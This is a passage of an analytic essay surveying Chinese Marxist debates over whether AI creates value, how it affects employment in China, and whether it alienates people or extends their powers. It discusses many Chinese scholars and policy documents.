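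Yu argues that people who think AI has refuted Marx overlook the shift from physical to mental labour, mistake a tool for a producer, and confuse concrete labour with abstract labour. Concrete labour is work of a particular kind, such as weaving or inspecting cloth, and it makes use values. Abstract labour is the same work considered simply as human effort, a share of society's total working time, and it makes value. When cameras replace the inspectors in a mill, the mill loses one kind of concrete labour. Yu points out that abstract labour remains in society because people spend their working time on something else, including running the AI.

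The distinction between concrete and abstract labour works well against anyone who generalises from a single factory. It does not help if AI takes over every kind of work, because abstract labour is not a separate activity that people could continue after all concrete labour had gone. Yu seems aware of this, since Yu's denials that AI can fully replace people include the qualification "at least at the present stage".

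Wang also argues from consumption. Machines do not buy things, so if AI had replaced the workers, nobody would be left to buy its products. Firms keep adding AI, however, and production continues. Wang concludes that the only reasonable explanation is that human labour is still the source of value. But continued sales show only that people have money, not what creates value. They might have earned the money in other industries, borrowed it or received it from the state.

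Both authors rely heavily on the fact that people make AI, but this cannot settle whether AI creates value. A weaver learned her skill from a teacher, but Marx credits the value she adds to her own labour, not the teacher's. If we credit everything an AI does to its makers, we need a reason to treat it differently from a trained person.

Competition gives a reason to doubt that AI could be a lasting source of profit for everyone who uses it, and a liberal economist could accept this reason. Any firm can buy or copy a machine that is on open sale, and firms with the same machine undercut each other until their products sell for little more than they cost to make. Firms cannot manufacture workers in this way, and people with nothing else to sell have to keep selling their time. The argument does not apply to a company that keeps a powerful model to itself.

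### A workerless industry and a workerless society

The example so far assumes that goods sell at their values. Marx dropped this assumption in the third volume of *Capital*, and Yu uses the result to explain how an industry with no workers can keep making a profit as long as other industries employ people.

An industry with no workers might spend 80, all of it on machines and materials. A second industry spends 40 on machines and materials and 40 on wages, and its workers produce 40 of surplus value. If goods sold at their values, the unstaffed industry would sell its output for 80 and make no profit, while the second would sell its output for 120 and make a 50% profit. Investors would move their money into the second industry, driving its price down and the other's up, until both sold at 100 and made 25%. The unstaffed industry's profit of 20 would then come from surplus value produced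 by the second industry's workers. Marx considered this case and remarked that a capitalist with no workers would have as much interest in the exploitation of the working class as any other capitalist.

This makes the theory more consistent but harder to test, because a firm's accounts cannot show whether its profit came from its own workers or someone else's.

Yu then considers a society in which nobody does productive work. Yu argues that AI can replace people as producers but not as consumers. Capital would be selling to itself, so it could not expand, and the system of production for exchange would collapse. Marx had joked in 1847 that it would be terrible for capital if machinery did away with the entire class of wage labourers, because without them capital is no longer capital. Yu concludes that the labour theory of value would then have completed its historical task. People would still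 work, but as free self-development rather than to earn a living.

The claim about consumers is open to doubt. One owner's robots could mine ore and another's could build ships, and the two owners could trade indefinitely. Wang thinks a market made up only of owners would soon be saturated, which might be true of bread but is less obvious for data centres or rockets. Such an economy would be grim for everyone else, but it would not necessarily break down.

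Yu and Wang also appear to disagree about what total automation would mean, but their positions are close. Wang thinks it would contradict the theory, while Yu thinks it would end the period the theory describes. But Wang also thinks AI may completely replace the work people do to survive, leaving them free for creative activity. In a market economy, that work includes most of the labour that creates value. Wang adapts Marx's aphorism about the hand-mill and the steam-mill to predict that the "intelligent mill" will produce socialism and communism.

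### Is a language model dead labour?

Wang and Yu firmly classify AI's contribution as transferred value. Xiao Feng, a philosopher at South China University of Technology, is less sure of this in *基于马克思对象化劳动理论的人工智能大模型探究* ("Large AI Models and Marx's Theory of Objectified Labour", 2024). Xiao agrees that a large language model is objectified labour. It contains the work of programmers, data labellers and chip makers, as well as the writing of everyone whose text went into the training data. Once training ends, its parameters are fixed, as one would expect of dead labour.

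But Xiao finds that, unlike a loom, AI adapts to new tasks, holds a conversation, and improves as its makers train it further on what people do with it. A teacher explaining something in person performs living labour, while a student looking it up in a book uses objectified labour. Xiao places a chatbot's explanation somewhere between the two. The result also depends on the user's questions and corrections, so it is hard to separate the person's contribution from the machine's. Xiao thinks that later models may have enough autonomy to count as a new kind of subject performing living labour, and uses the phrase "silicon-based labour".

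If Xiao means this literally, it undermines the arithmetic. A model that performs some living labour would count partly as labour rather than machinery, and an unstaffed factory could produce new value. Xiao does not go that far, concluding instead that a model nobody uses is a dead thing without value and that its so-called self-evolution happens only through interaction with people. The blurring thus concerns how the machine behaves and leaves the rule about value unchanged. Xiao never explains why a machine that did everything a living worker does would still create no new value.

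Xiao's article also quotes Marx's remark that science takes far less labour time to reproduce than it first took to produce, which poses a problem for the orthodox defence. For Marx, a thing's value depends on the labour needed to reproduce it now. Engineers may spend years on a model, but copying the finished file takes almost no labour, so the model should have very little value to pass on. The engineers' work would then explain why the model is useful, but not much of what customers pay for it.

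One answer is that customers pay rent, a charge for access to something the owner can keep from others. Wen Xu (2025) argues in *对象化数智劳动* ("Objectified Digital-Intelligent Labour") that AI companies collect monopoly rents on infrastructure that society as a whole has helped to build. Rent, like the profit of 20 in the unstaffed industry, is a claim on value that people create elsewhere.

Wen, a researcher at Fudan University, also looks for hidden labour among users. People who use a chatbot give it data that developers can use to improve the model. Wen treats the model as an accumulation of this past labour, which users overlook because they see only the finished answer. Wen writes that when ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, digital capital gained the workers it needed. Models can save a great deal of direct labour, but Wen insists that the creation of value still depends on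 human labour in general.

Extending the theory this way creates problems. Yu points out that in Marx's analysis, labour is productive for capital only if it helps capital to expand and someone is employed to do it. Chatbot users meet the first condition but have no employer. Yu therefore wants a new definition of productive labour, whereas Wen largely writes as if one already existed. Measurement is another problem. Marx calculated the rate of exploitation by dividing surplus value by wages, which for unpaid users means dividing by zero. Wen also doesn't offer a way to tell how much of an evening spent chatting with a model counts as work. If all of it does, almost any profit an AI company makes could count as evidence of hidden labour.

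### The dispute over the general intellect

The Italian autonomists looked for value outside the factory before Chinese Marxists did. Their movement grew out of the workers' movements of the 1960s and 1970s and made Marx's "Fragment on Machines" famous. One of them, the philosopher Paolo Virno, thought Marx had located the general intellect too much in machinery. Virno argued that since the decline of the assembly line, the general intellect has existed mainly in living people's ability to speak, learn, imagine and cooperate. A software team or a call centre uses these abilities directly, and they cannot be reduced to fixed capital.

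Chen rejects this, arguing that the autonomists neglected the capitalist social relations in Marx's text and that AI has made Virno's argument outdated. Machines now reproduce much of what Virno reserved for people, including conversation and the use of general knowledge, so one can no longer assume that these abilities exist only as living labour.

Chen's first objection is somewhat unfair, since the autonomists wrote at length about capital's control over workers. The second is stronger, but it undermines the labour theory more than Chen acknowledges. If the general intellect is active only in people, capital still depends on them, even if hours of work no longer measure what they contribute. If it is also active in machines, as Chen holds, capital may not need people at all. Chen avoids this conclusion by turning to Marx's forecast of a society that measures wealth in free time. But Chen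 treats free time as a new measure of value, whereas Marx expected production based on value to break down.

Other authors stay closer to Virno. Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025), in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度* ("The Limits and Validity of Labour Emancipation in the Age of AI"), argue that AI leaves less room for living labour but also turns the general intellect into a collective one. They see open-source communities as resisting capital's monopoly on knowledge, but doubt that such cooperation can break capital's control of the technology. Li (2026), in *From Classic Labor to the Labor of the ‘General Intellect’*, expects research, art and teaching to become the main forms of labour. This would keep people at the centre of production only if AI does not learn to do these jobs too.

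### The argument in equations

Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, turns the orthodox position into a formal model. Song is a computer scientist with posts in South Korea and at Lanzhou University in China, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In the model, surplus value is

s = (φ − w) × (1 − α) × L

where φ is the new value that a unit of labour adds, w is its wage, L is the total amount of work to do and α is the share that firms have handed over to AI. What remains for people is (1 − α)L. The example at the start of this section is a simple case of the formula. There are 20 units of work, each earns 1 and adds 2, and AI takes over three-quarters of them, so 5 units remain and the surplus is 5.

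The profit rate is this surplus divided by everything the owners lay out:

r = s ÷ [c₀ + mαL + w(1 − α)L]

Here c₀ is the existing equipment and m is the cost of replacing one unit of labour with AI. Song shows that r always falls as α rises, even when AI is cheaper than labour, and reaches zero when AI replaces all labour.

Song also distinguishes between the work AI can do and the work firms have given it. Firms wait until AI is about as cheap as workers, and then need time to reorganise. In the model's numerical run, the cost of AI matches the wage at time 31, and AI can do 99% of the work at time 40 but doesn't do that much until time 49. Profit starts at 86% and rises at first, because new work appears faster than AI takes over the old. By the end it is below 5%. Song chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not a forecast. The proposed remedies include wage subsidies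 and introducing AI more slowly, partly to sustain surplus value, which is an unusual goal for a model in the Marxist tradition.

The main assumption is that AI transfers value but never creates it. Song says openly that the result follows directly from this assumption. The equations therefore show what follows if AI does not create value, but they cannot help anyone decide whether it does.

The baseline model also holds the ratio of surplus value to wages constant, whereas Marx expected cheaper food and clothing to raise it. A rising ratio could delay the fall in profit but not prevent it, because the surplus can never exceed the total value that the remaining workers add. A bigger problem is that Song keeps the value of equipment, c₀, fixed. If AI also builds the machines, replacements contain no living labour, so their value should shrink towards zero as well. In the limit, the profit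 rate becomes zero divided by zero, which has no definite value.

The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio had challenged this line of reasoning in 1961. He proved that if competitive firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages do not rise, the general rate of profit cannot fall. His proof uses prices and physical quantities and does not need labour values. An economy without workers might start the year with 100 robots and, after all wear and repairs, end it with 110. Its owners would have gained 10% in robots but nothing in labour value, and a Marxist has to explain why they should care about labour value.

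### AI and the abolition of value

Some Chinese Marxists apparently welcome what the last row of the table describes. Yanis Varoufakis, a research fellow at Fudan University and former finance minister of Greece, reports that they see AI as the material basis for abolishing value (*China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, 2026, a column republished by Pearls and Irritations). Two years earlier, he writes, a professor in a leading Chinese economics department had told him that most colleagues "pay only lip service to Marxism".

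On his account, these economists feared a "rent trap", in which competition drives down industrial profits, investors turn to property and other assets that yield rent, and industry declines. They think AI is deepening this trap in the United States, where companies build AI agents to rent out as services. Chinese firms concentrate instead on manufacturing, and open models are available cheaply to small manufacturers. If the labour needed to make goods falls towards zero in all industries at once, the goods keep their use value but lose almost all their exchange value. There would then be little profit to invest in assets, and China would no longer need to export so much.

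The open models fit this arithmetic well, because the first firm earns 54% only until the others catch up, and cheap models let them catch up sooner. But the return still falls to 7.7% in both Chongqing and Detroit. According to Varoufakis, the economists answer that the Chinese state puts long-term aims above quick gains and can automate without fearing for profits. He doubts whether that state would share the gains or wither away.

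Varoufakis relies on private conversations with people he does not name, and he does not say how many there were. His column is reasonable evidence that some Chinese economists talk this way, but poor evidence of how common the view is. Parts of the view appear in print. Yu and Chen both look forward to a society in which value no longer exists. Xu Jingyi (2025), in *马克思机器体系理论视域下人工智能技术资本主义应用困境研究* ("The Capitalist Application of AI in the Light of Marx's Theory of Machinery"), argues that AI under capitalism draws investment away from the real economy, and recommends combining AI with real industry under socialism. Varoufakis also reports a claim that is less suited to a Party-approved journal. Several of the economists told him in early 2025 that China's trade surplus was the result of a class war against Chinese as well as Western workers.

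### Could any evidence refute the theory?

Adam Smith counted a farmer's cattle as productive labourers, while Marx counted only people. Observing cattle could not settle this disagreement, because the two men were using different definitions. If value simply means socially necessary human labour time, then no AI can create it, however capable. That is true by definition, so we learn nothing about AI from it. A machine that creates no value in this sense might still do every job better than people do.

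Definitions can be more or less useful, so Marxists still need a reason to define value in terms of labour. The American economist John Roemer showed in 1982 that the mathematics does not single out labour. Any input that goes into making everything else, such as energy or steel, can serve as the measure of value, and it will turn out to be "exploited" just as labour is whenever profits are positive. One could build the same kind of theory on computing power. The best reply is that workers, unlike steel, have interests and can go on strike. Counting in labour time shows how much of people's lives goes into maintaining themselves and how much into enriching someone else. That is a good reason to keep the concept, but it makes the theory an account of how people treat each other, which explains less about where profits come from.

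Marx wanted more than this, and some of his claims can be tested. If labour regulates prices, goods that take more labour should generally cost more. Economists such as Anwar Shaikh have found a close match between labour and prices across industries, though critics reply that this reflects industry size, since large industries have both more labour and more sales. Marx's theory also predicts that profit rates will fall as AI removes living labour from production as a whole.

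If working hours fell by nine-tenths worldwide and profit rates stayed at their current level for decades despite real competition, this ought to count heavily against the theory. But a defender could say that the remaining engineers perform very complex labour, that billions of users work without pay, or that the profits are really rent. Each explanation might be right in a particular case, but together they can fit almost any figures unless someone decides beforehand how much an engineer's hour counts for and which users count as working.

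Neither Wang nor Yu attempts this. Wang comes closer to naming a possible refutation, conceding that the complete replacement of human labour would contradict the theory. Yu treats the same outcome as the theory's fulfilment. Yu also suggests that the claim that AI has disproved Marx is, in a sense, one way capital hides the fact that labour creates value.

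## What do Chinese Marxists say about jobs lost to AI?

Much of what Chinese Marxists write about AI and jobs concerns what determines whether AI leads to layoffs or shorter working hours. Marx described both outcomes. For example, if a language model halves the work in a claims office where 100 clerks work 40 hours a week, the insurer can dismiss 50 clerks and keep the rest on full time, or keep all 100 and cut their week to 20 hours. The office settles the same number of claims either way.

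### A reserve army or free time

In *Capital*, Marx called unemployed workers an industrial reserve army, and argued that capitalism both produces this army and needs it. The dismissed clerks compete with the 50 who stayed, who accept lower pay or longer hours for fear of losing their jobs. Those 50 may soon be working 45 hours a week. When business picks up, the insurer can hire quickly without raising wages.

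The other outcome is free time for everyone, which Marx hoped for in the *Grundrisse*. In the third volume of *Capital*, he called a shorter working day the basic condition of the "realm of freedom", where people develop their abilities for their own sake.

Sharing out the remaining work is easier than sharing out the money. If an insurer halves its clerks' week to 20 hours and keeps their hourly wage the same, each clerk loses half her income. If it keeps their weekly wage the same, it pays them as much as before and also has to pay for the AI model. Someone has to give up part of the gain, so people soon start arguing about who owns the model.

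### Liu Haijun's employment paradox

Liu Haijun (2021), of Tianjin Normal University's School of Marxism, treats ownership as decisive in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilising Role of AI and the Paradoxes of Its Development"). Liu describes an "employment paradox", in which AI raises output and cuts the labour time people need, yet puts more of them out of work. Earlier machines moved workers from farms to factories and then into services, but Liu doubts there is another sector for the people AI displaces. A system that turns orders directly into production plans eliminates the jobs of the managers and technicians in between. Some of them can take lower-paid work, but hardly any can move up into creative jobs.

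Liu takes the worst case from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has warned of a "useless class" that contributes nothing to the economy, politics or the arts, lives on public support and passes the time with drugs and computer games. Liu replies that the problem is having no income, not having no work. Under private ownership, workers have an income only while their work produces surplus value for someone else. Once a machine does the work more cheaply, they lose both work and income, and they look useless because capitalists no longer need them. If the public owned the machines, Liu argues, the labour saved could become free time for everyone.

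This argument explains well why free time does not come automatically, but it does not show that public ownership would provide it. According to the Chinese government, state enterprises laid off some 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. Liu could answer that the government had told those firms to compete in a market, so they behaved as any capitalist firm would. But that would mean competition and government priorities matter as well as ownership.

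Liu also expects AI to bring about public ownership. Liu argues that private property rests on scarcity, first of slaves, then of land and then of machines. Scientific knowledge, in contrast, is naturally shareable, and only patents make it exclusive. That may be true of a published algorithm, but the chips, power stations and data centres that run it are scarce, and their owners can easily keep others out.

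### Workers as maintainers of the algorithm

Yang Tianyu's *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives* (2026) focuses more on the people who keep their jobs. The article appeared in April on the Marxism Research Network of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and has an unofficial English translation. In the workplaces Yang describes, an AI system schedules production and checks quality, while the worker becomes an executor, a collaborator or a "maintainer of the algorithm".

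A few engineers set goals for the system, and everyone else receives tasks from it. The order of these tasks changes with sales data, and each worker sees only a fragment of the product. Factories that had moved on from the assembly line still needed experienced, versatile workers to direct production from a control room, but Yang thinks AI now replaces these workers too.

In one of Yang's examples, a sensor in a factory worker's wristwatch records every movement, and software uses the data to adjust the workload. The firm can then fill slack minutes in the existing shift, so it does not need a longer one. Yang expects this to raise surplus value, as competition from the unemployed does. But Yang concedes that there is no clear evidence so far that AI has reduced the total number of jobs.

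Yang then argues that capitalism will stop the usual Western remedies from working, starting with shorter hours. One French proposal would have cut the working week from 39 hours to 33 and pay by 5%, increasing employment by 10%, or two million jobs. On those figures, employers would have paid about 4.5% more in wages for 7% fewer hours of work, so they had good reason to object. But Yang does not mention that France did introduce a 35-hour week in 2000, and lowered employers' social contributions to help pay for it.

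Yang opposes using taxes to fund a basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, because the taxes would reduce profits. Firms would then automate more, so more people would need the payment and taxes would have to rise again. Yang would instead fund it from the profits of state-owned enterprises. Since these firms belong to the whole people, the payment would be a return on capital and could rise well above subsistence. Yang would also use state profits to top up casual workers' social insurance and to finance citizens' creative projects, in which they would hold shares. The Party could also order every firm to shorten the working day.

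The sums are small at present. China's state capital budget, which collects the government's returns from its companies, took in roughly 680 billion yuan in 2024, less than 500 yuan for each of 1.4 billion people. Distributing the entire profit of the non-financial state enterprises, about 4.35 trillion yuan, would give each person only about 3,100 yuan and leave the firms no profit to invest. Yang's plan therefore depends on AI multiplying these profits. The Party may well have the power to shorten the working day, but the National Bureau of Statistics found that employees of Chinese enterprises worked about 49 hours a week in 2024, compared with the legal standard of 40.

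### Will knowledge work replace the lost jobs?

Te Li, an economist at Yunnan Open University, is more hopeful about the work that remains. In an essay published the same month in the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, he predicts that machines will take over standardised tasks and that knowledge work will become the main form of labour. He thinks the standard week might fall to between 20 and 30 hours. People would still do the work he thinks machines cannot do, such as complex decisions, value judgements and emotional communication.

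Wang Tian'en, a philosopher at Shanghai University, uses a similar division to resolve the old puzzle of why Marx and Engels wrote of abolishing labour but also called it people's first need. In *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* ("An Unfolding of Marx and Engels' Labor Theory in Information Technology"), Wang Tian'en (2024) argues that they wanted to abolish repetitive toil, and that AI can take this over and leave people the creative work with information that they would choose to do anyway.

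Te Li and Yang disagree about how many such jobs there will be. Te Li cites a 2020 World Economic Forum forecast that automation would remove 85 million jobs worldwide by 2025 and create 97 million. Yang quotes the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, who thought the new knowledge workers would be very few compared with the people "thinking machines" replaced, and adds that generative AI has begun to take over intellectual and creative work too. Neither prediction settles the matter, because Rifkin was writing in the 1990s and the World Economic Forum figures are a forecast rather than a count of jobs actually lost and created.

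Yang's scepticism is more convincing because Te Li mostly describes which tasks will be left, not who will pay people to do them. A country may have room for many more teachers and artists, but a dismissed claims clerk needs someone to train and employ her. Te Li trusts in lifelong learning and socialist institutions, but he is more specific about existing workplaces, where he proposes algorithmic committees and audits to give workers a say in how software manages them.

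### What is happening to jobs in China

Official figures show no collapse in employment. In his *政府工作报告* ("Government Work Report"), Premier Li Qiang (2026) announced 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025 and an average urban unemployment rate of 5.2%. But the jobs figure counts people who start urban jobs and subtracts only those who retire or die, so a clerk who loses her job to AI and becomes a courier adds to it. The figure can therefore be positive even when total employment falls, as it apparently did by about 1% that year. An ageing population could explain much of that fall.

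Optimists point to vacancies. According to Huanqiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026), a commentary on job opportunities in industrial change, employers want 3.5 AI specialists and more than five robotics specialists for every one available. These ratios are good news for engineers, but they do not show how many vacancies there are or whether a former clerk could fill one.

Economists have found more direct signs of displacement. In *智能技术渗透、劳动力市场变革与技术红利释放* ("The Spread of Intelligent Technology, Labour-Market Change and the Technology Dividend"), Yin Yanhui, Miao Yan and Sun Xiangdong (2024) combined data from the International Federation of Robotics with a model of the whole Chinese economy. They concluded that China is still at the stage where machines replace people. Their model predicts that in the long run AI will mainly continue to replace workers, and that wages will rise but labour's share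 of income will fall. Robots are an imperfect stand-in for language models, and a forecast is weaker evidence than an observed result. Still, these economists expect labour's share to fall in China, while Yang calls such a fall AI's "capital bias" and blames it on capitalism.

China may soon have better data on how AI affects jobs. In their research review *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等* ("How Does Progress in AI Affect Inequality?"), Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) of Peking University call for better measures of how much firms actually use AI, and for studies of casual workers and young people in entry-level jobs. In October 2026 the government ordered a special survey of AI's effects on employment and planned new research centres to study them, according to *事关AI，国务院办公厅重磅发布* (2026), a report in the newspaper 证券时报 on the government's new employment guidelines.

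The General Office of the State Council (2026) issued these guidelines as *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* ("Opinions on Adapting to AI and Building an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development"). The office wants AI used first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and tells officials to be cautious about how widely and how fast labour-intensive industries adopt it. Where a project needs market-access approval and could eliminate many jobs, reviewers must assess the risk to employment. The office also encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they give workers advance notice and help them find other work, but this is voluntary and the guidelines set no minimum notice.

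Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that Wei Qijia, a researcher at the State Information Center, proposes regulating job displacement that brings no corresponding social benefit. Such regulation would give officials a reason to reject a profitable project.

These policies are hard to reconcile with the idea that ownership decides the outcome, because they are meant to influence where and how fast firms use AI, whoever owns the firms. A Marxist could reply that only a state not controlled by capital would dare to slow a profitable technology. This reply will be more convincing if officials actually reject such projects.

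Chinese labour arbitrators have already had to decide whether a company can dismiss a worker because it has adopted AI. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a map-data collector whose employer had switched to AI and closed the department. The company relied on a legal clause that allows dismissal after a major change in objective circumstances. The arbitrators held that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision and the company could not pass the risk on to its employee. A Chinese worker who is unlawfully dismissed and does not return to the job is normally entitled to double severance pay. This makes it more expensive to replace workers, but employers can still do so by negotiating a settlement or finding them other work.

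Taxi drivers in Wuhan had less protection, because no employer had dismissed them. By the summer of 2024, Baidu, a private technology company, was running more than 400 driverless taxis in the city and charging much less than ordinary taxis. A local taxi firm petitioned officials to restrict the driverless cars, complaining that they were taking work from people at the bottom of society. The firm had already withdrawn 4 of its 159 cars because their drivers earned too little. This shows how a driver can lose a living without anyone having to pay severance, though it is weak evidence of mass displacement.

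Many people who cannot find other work turn to food delivery. The sociologist Chen Long worked as a rider in Beijing for five and a half months in 2018, and found that software and customers had taken over much of the supervision that managers used to do. The data riders produced made this control more precise. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that the maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Yang's account of software that makes workers do more in each hour fits these riders well.

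### How Chinese Marxists explain Chinese job losses

Yang accepts that AI makes work more fragmented and irregular in China too, but argues that it does less harm there because unions and wage talks survive under Party leadership. Firms that want to shift risk onto workers are therefore, in Yang's view, "objectively unable to do so". Yang cites wage talks that the official trade union federation has promoted at 12 leading platforms, covering 17.8 million workers. But the federation counted about 84 million people in new forms of employment in a survey published in 2023, so the talks cover roughly a fifth of them.

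Under the October guidelines, officials plan to expand a pilot scheme for injury cover and to act against firms whose algorithms violate workers' right to rest. These plans also suggest that firms can still push risks onto workers.

Some of Yang's evidence about capitalism even comes from China. Yang argues that the new jobs enrich a few people and leave most behind, using the example of "all-media operators", such as livestreamers and video bloggers. China's labour ministry added this occupation to its official list in 2020.

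Yang also condemns "AI sweatshops" in developing countries, where people who label training data can earn as little as 30 cents for four hours' work. The October guidelines steer data labelling towards China's central and western regions, which are generally poorer than the coast, to create jobs. Chinese labellers may well have better pay and conditions, but Yang does not compare the two groups, so the article cannot show that ownership explains any difference.

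Liu Haijun comes close to comparing China with capitalist countries. Liu quotes forecasts that AI could replace 47% of jobs in the United States, 35% in Britain and 49% in Japan, and a Chinese estimate that it will affect about 77% of workers in China within 20 years, or 66% if farming is left out. These forecasts do not show that China is more exposed, because the Chinese estimate counts workers affected, not jobs replaced. Liu then blames capitalist private ownership for the whole employment paradox and never returns to the Chinese workers.

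Other authors divide their attention in a similar way. In *马克思机器大生产理论在数字经济时代的实践与启示* ("Marx's Theory of Large-Scale Machine Production in the Digital Economy"), Zhang Guosheng compares nineteenth-century Britain with the United States since 1980. Productivity rose quickly in both while workers' incomes stagnated, and Zhang draws lessons for China. Xu Jingyi associates AI under capitalism with waves of unemployment and AI under socialism with shared wealth. In *资本主义智能化生产的马克思主义政治经济学分析* ("A Marxist Political Economy of Capitalist Intelligent Production"), Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu criticise capitalist firms for using AI to exploit workers more effectively, and expect the technology to reach its full potential in China. Te Li discusses delivery riders, but the research he cites on platform work includes an American study of Uber drivers.

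There are exceptions. In *人工智能发展、生产方式变化与全体人民共同富裕的实现* ("AI, Changes in the Mode of Production and Common Prosperity for All"), Chen Mingsheng (2024) expects AI to replace labour on a large scale in China itself. Chen thinks this will gradually make a basic income or something similar necessary and affordable, while the public sector grows and people gain leisure. *人工智能促进共同富裕的理论逻辑、现实难题和实现路径* ("AI and Common Prosperity", 2024) identifies problems within China, including a lack of AI training for low-skilled workers.

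Officials usually explain Chinese employment problems without mentioning capital. According to *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026), the State Council's employment plan for 2026–2030 identifies supply and demand as the "principal contradiction". Mao used this phrase for the conflict that dominates a situation, such as the struggle between workers and capitalists. In the plan, it refers to a poor match between people and jobs, which officials can try to fix through training and better recruitment services.

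Wang Song, a lecturer at the Party's central school for officials, stays closer to Marx. At a forum, according to Yicai Global, Wang discussed the "Engels' pause", the decades of early British industrialisation when output per worker grew much faster than wages. Wang called such pauses temporary and attributed them to the relations of production that form around a technology. Wang proposed sharing the gains, promoting harmonious labour relations, helping smaller firms innovate and cooperating internationally, but none of these remedies requires a change of ownership.

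Political caution probably explains some of this, since it is safer to write about unemployment in America than to accuse Chinese firms of building a reserve army. Yet Marx's argument applies to any firm that hires people for wages and competes for profit, which includes most of China's large platforms. Chinese Marxists could reasonably argue that state ownership and Party control weaken the effect. They could test this by comparing what happens to displaced workers in Chinese state firms, in Chinese private firms, and in countries such as Germany that have strong unions and a mostly private economy.

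A November 2026 commentary on *Qiushi*'s website is franker than many of these articles in admitting that the jobs AI creates will not automatically offset those it replaces. It recommends that firms use efficiency gains to create more jobs and raise pay, but does not explain why a private firm would do so. Marx thought competition would push firms to cut jobs and wages instead.

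## Does AI alienate people or extend their powers?

Marx's idea of alienation also covers people who keep their jobs, and Chinese Marxists have extended it to people at leisure. They disagree about whether a technology such as AI can alienate people in its own right or only through those who own it. Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, argued in 2020 that AI has become a new alien force over people, in an article later published in English as *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022). Wang Shuixing, whose defence of the labour theory of value is discussed above, replied in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的“新确证”* ("AI and the 'New Confirmation' of Human Essence in Marx", 2022) that AI confirms and enlarges what human beings are.

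### Marx's four forms of alienation

In 1844 Marx described workers' alienation from their product, from the activity of work, from human nature and from other people. All four kinds can affect a travel writer who has published several hundred essays on a website. The site's owners train a language model on its archive, and the model drafts travel pieces in seconds. The owners pay the writer a small fee for each draft she corrects.

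Marx explained alienation from the product by comparing it with religion. The more people put into God, the less they keep in themselves, and the more a worker puts into things that someone else owns, the poorer she becomes. The writer's essays helped to build a model that competes with her, and every good essay she adds improves it. But her case differs from that of a weaver, who loses the cloth when the mill owner takes it. The writer still has her essays and has lost only control over what others make from them. Her contribution to the model is also tiny, because the model draws on the work of many other people.

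Marx then argued that a product could not be alien to its maker unless the work of making it was already alien to her, since the product only sums up that work. Such a worker feels at home when she is not working, and avoids work "like the plague" when nothing forces her to do it. The writer used to choose her own destinations and could spend a week on one paragraph. Now she takes whichever draft comes next, while software counts how many she finishes.

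Alienation from human nature depends on Marx's idea that a human being is a "species-being", which he explained by contrast with animals. A bee builds what it needs without being able to step back from what it is doing, whereas people can make their own activity an object of will and thought. They also produce things they do not need, shape them by "the laws of beauty", and recognise themselves in the world they have made. Alienated labour reduces this capacity to a means of staying alive. The writer, for example, used to write partly to find out what she thought of a place, but now she corrects sentences to pay the rent.

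Marx thought that people alienated from their work also become alienated from each other, because they carry their relation to their work into their relations with other people. The writer comes to see her colleagues as rivals for the next batch of drafts. Her readers no longer know whether anyone visited the town in her article, so they stop writing to her about it.

If the writers bought the site and ran it as a cooperative, they could keep the model, share the income and use the software only for bus times and hotel prices. They would own the product and could choose their own assignments again. But competition from other sites might push them back towards publishing as many drafts as possible, and readers might still wonder who wrote what they read. Sun would probably attribute some of this trouble to the technology itself, while Wang would look for its cause in the market.

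### Sun's alien force

Sun thinks AI, though still immature, has begun to rule the people who made it. Intelligent technology now supports the whole of society, so people have to live at its pace and by its rules. Sun calls them "vassals" and "slaves" of a high-speed intelligent system, whether or not they notice its control.

Sun next argues that the "digital poor", whose work intelligent systems take over, lose the opportunities and sense of worth that work gave them, until the global economy has no place for them and their lives become "empty and absurd". They have lost the work itself, which goes beyond the situation Marx analysed in 1844, where workers suffered from doing work that belonged to someone else.

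Sun also argues that intelligent robots blur the boundary between people and machines. People have long thought of themselves as the only conscious agents. A machine that seems to think and converse unsettles this belief and makes "What is man?" a practical question as well as a philosophical one.

Sun's *论数字资本主义时代的消费异化* ("On Consumer Alienation in the Age of Digital Capitalism", 2022) separates a "logic of capital" from a "logic of technology", which offers an answer to the possible objection that most of the above describes capitalism with better machines. In Sun's account, consumers are a means to profit under the logic of capital. Technology has its own structure and tendency towards efficiency, and so tends to exclude people and places that have no practical use. For example, digital networks connect "useful people" in rich countries and wealthy districts but leave out the digital poor.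 Sun writes that private ownership amplifies technology's autonomy, which implies that technology would have some autonomy without private ownership.

Sun argues that alienation has also become more comfortable. Marx's worker was miserable at work and felt better at home, whereas today's consumers feel at ease only when consuming digital products and are lost without their phones. People at the same dinner table message each other. Recommendation software seems to predict what they want better than they can themselves, and Sun writes that the old capitalism of "people eating people" has turned into "algorithms eating people".

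This makes alienation harder to recognise. Marx could point to the worker's unhappiness, but Sun has to tell contented people that their needs are false, and gives no independent test of which needs are real. Sun's extreme examples, such as teenagers who sell a kidney to buy Apple products, do little to show that someone who simply likes her phone is alienated.

### Wang's new confirmation

Wang calls Sun's "new alienation" doomsday talk about AI, along with the singularity and the "useless class", and warns Chinese scholars against blindly following Western academic discourse. His own argument starts from three statements by Marx, which locate human essence in human beings themselves, in their labour and in the whole of their social relations. Wang infers that this essence has no fixed content and grows as history goes on.

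Wang then argues that AI enriches human essence in all three respects. Implants and gene editing may give people stronger bodies and minds. Machines take over dull or exhausting work and leave people the work that needs intuition, feeling and imagination. A smartphone lets its user find out more and get to know more people. Wang's general principle is that all technology is human technology, so human essence develops exactly as technology does, and since technology has no final limit, human essence has none either.

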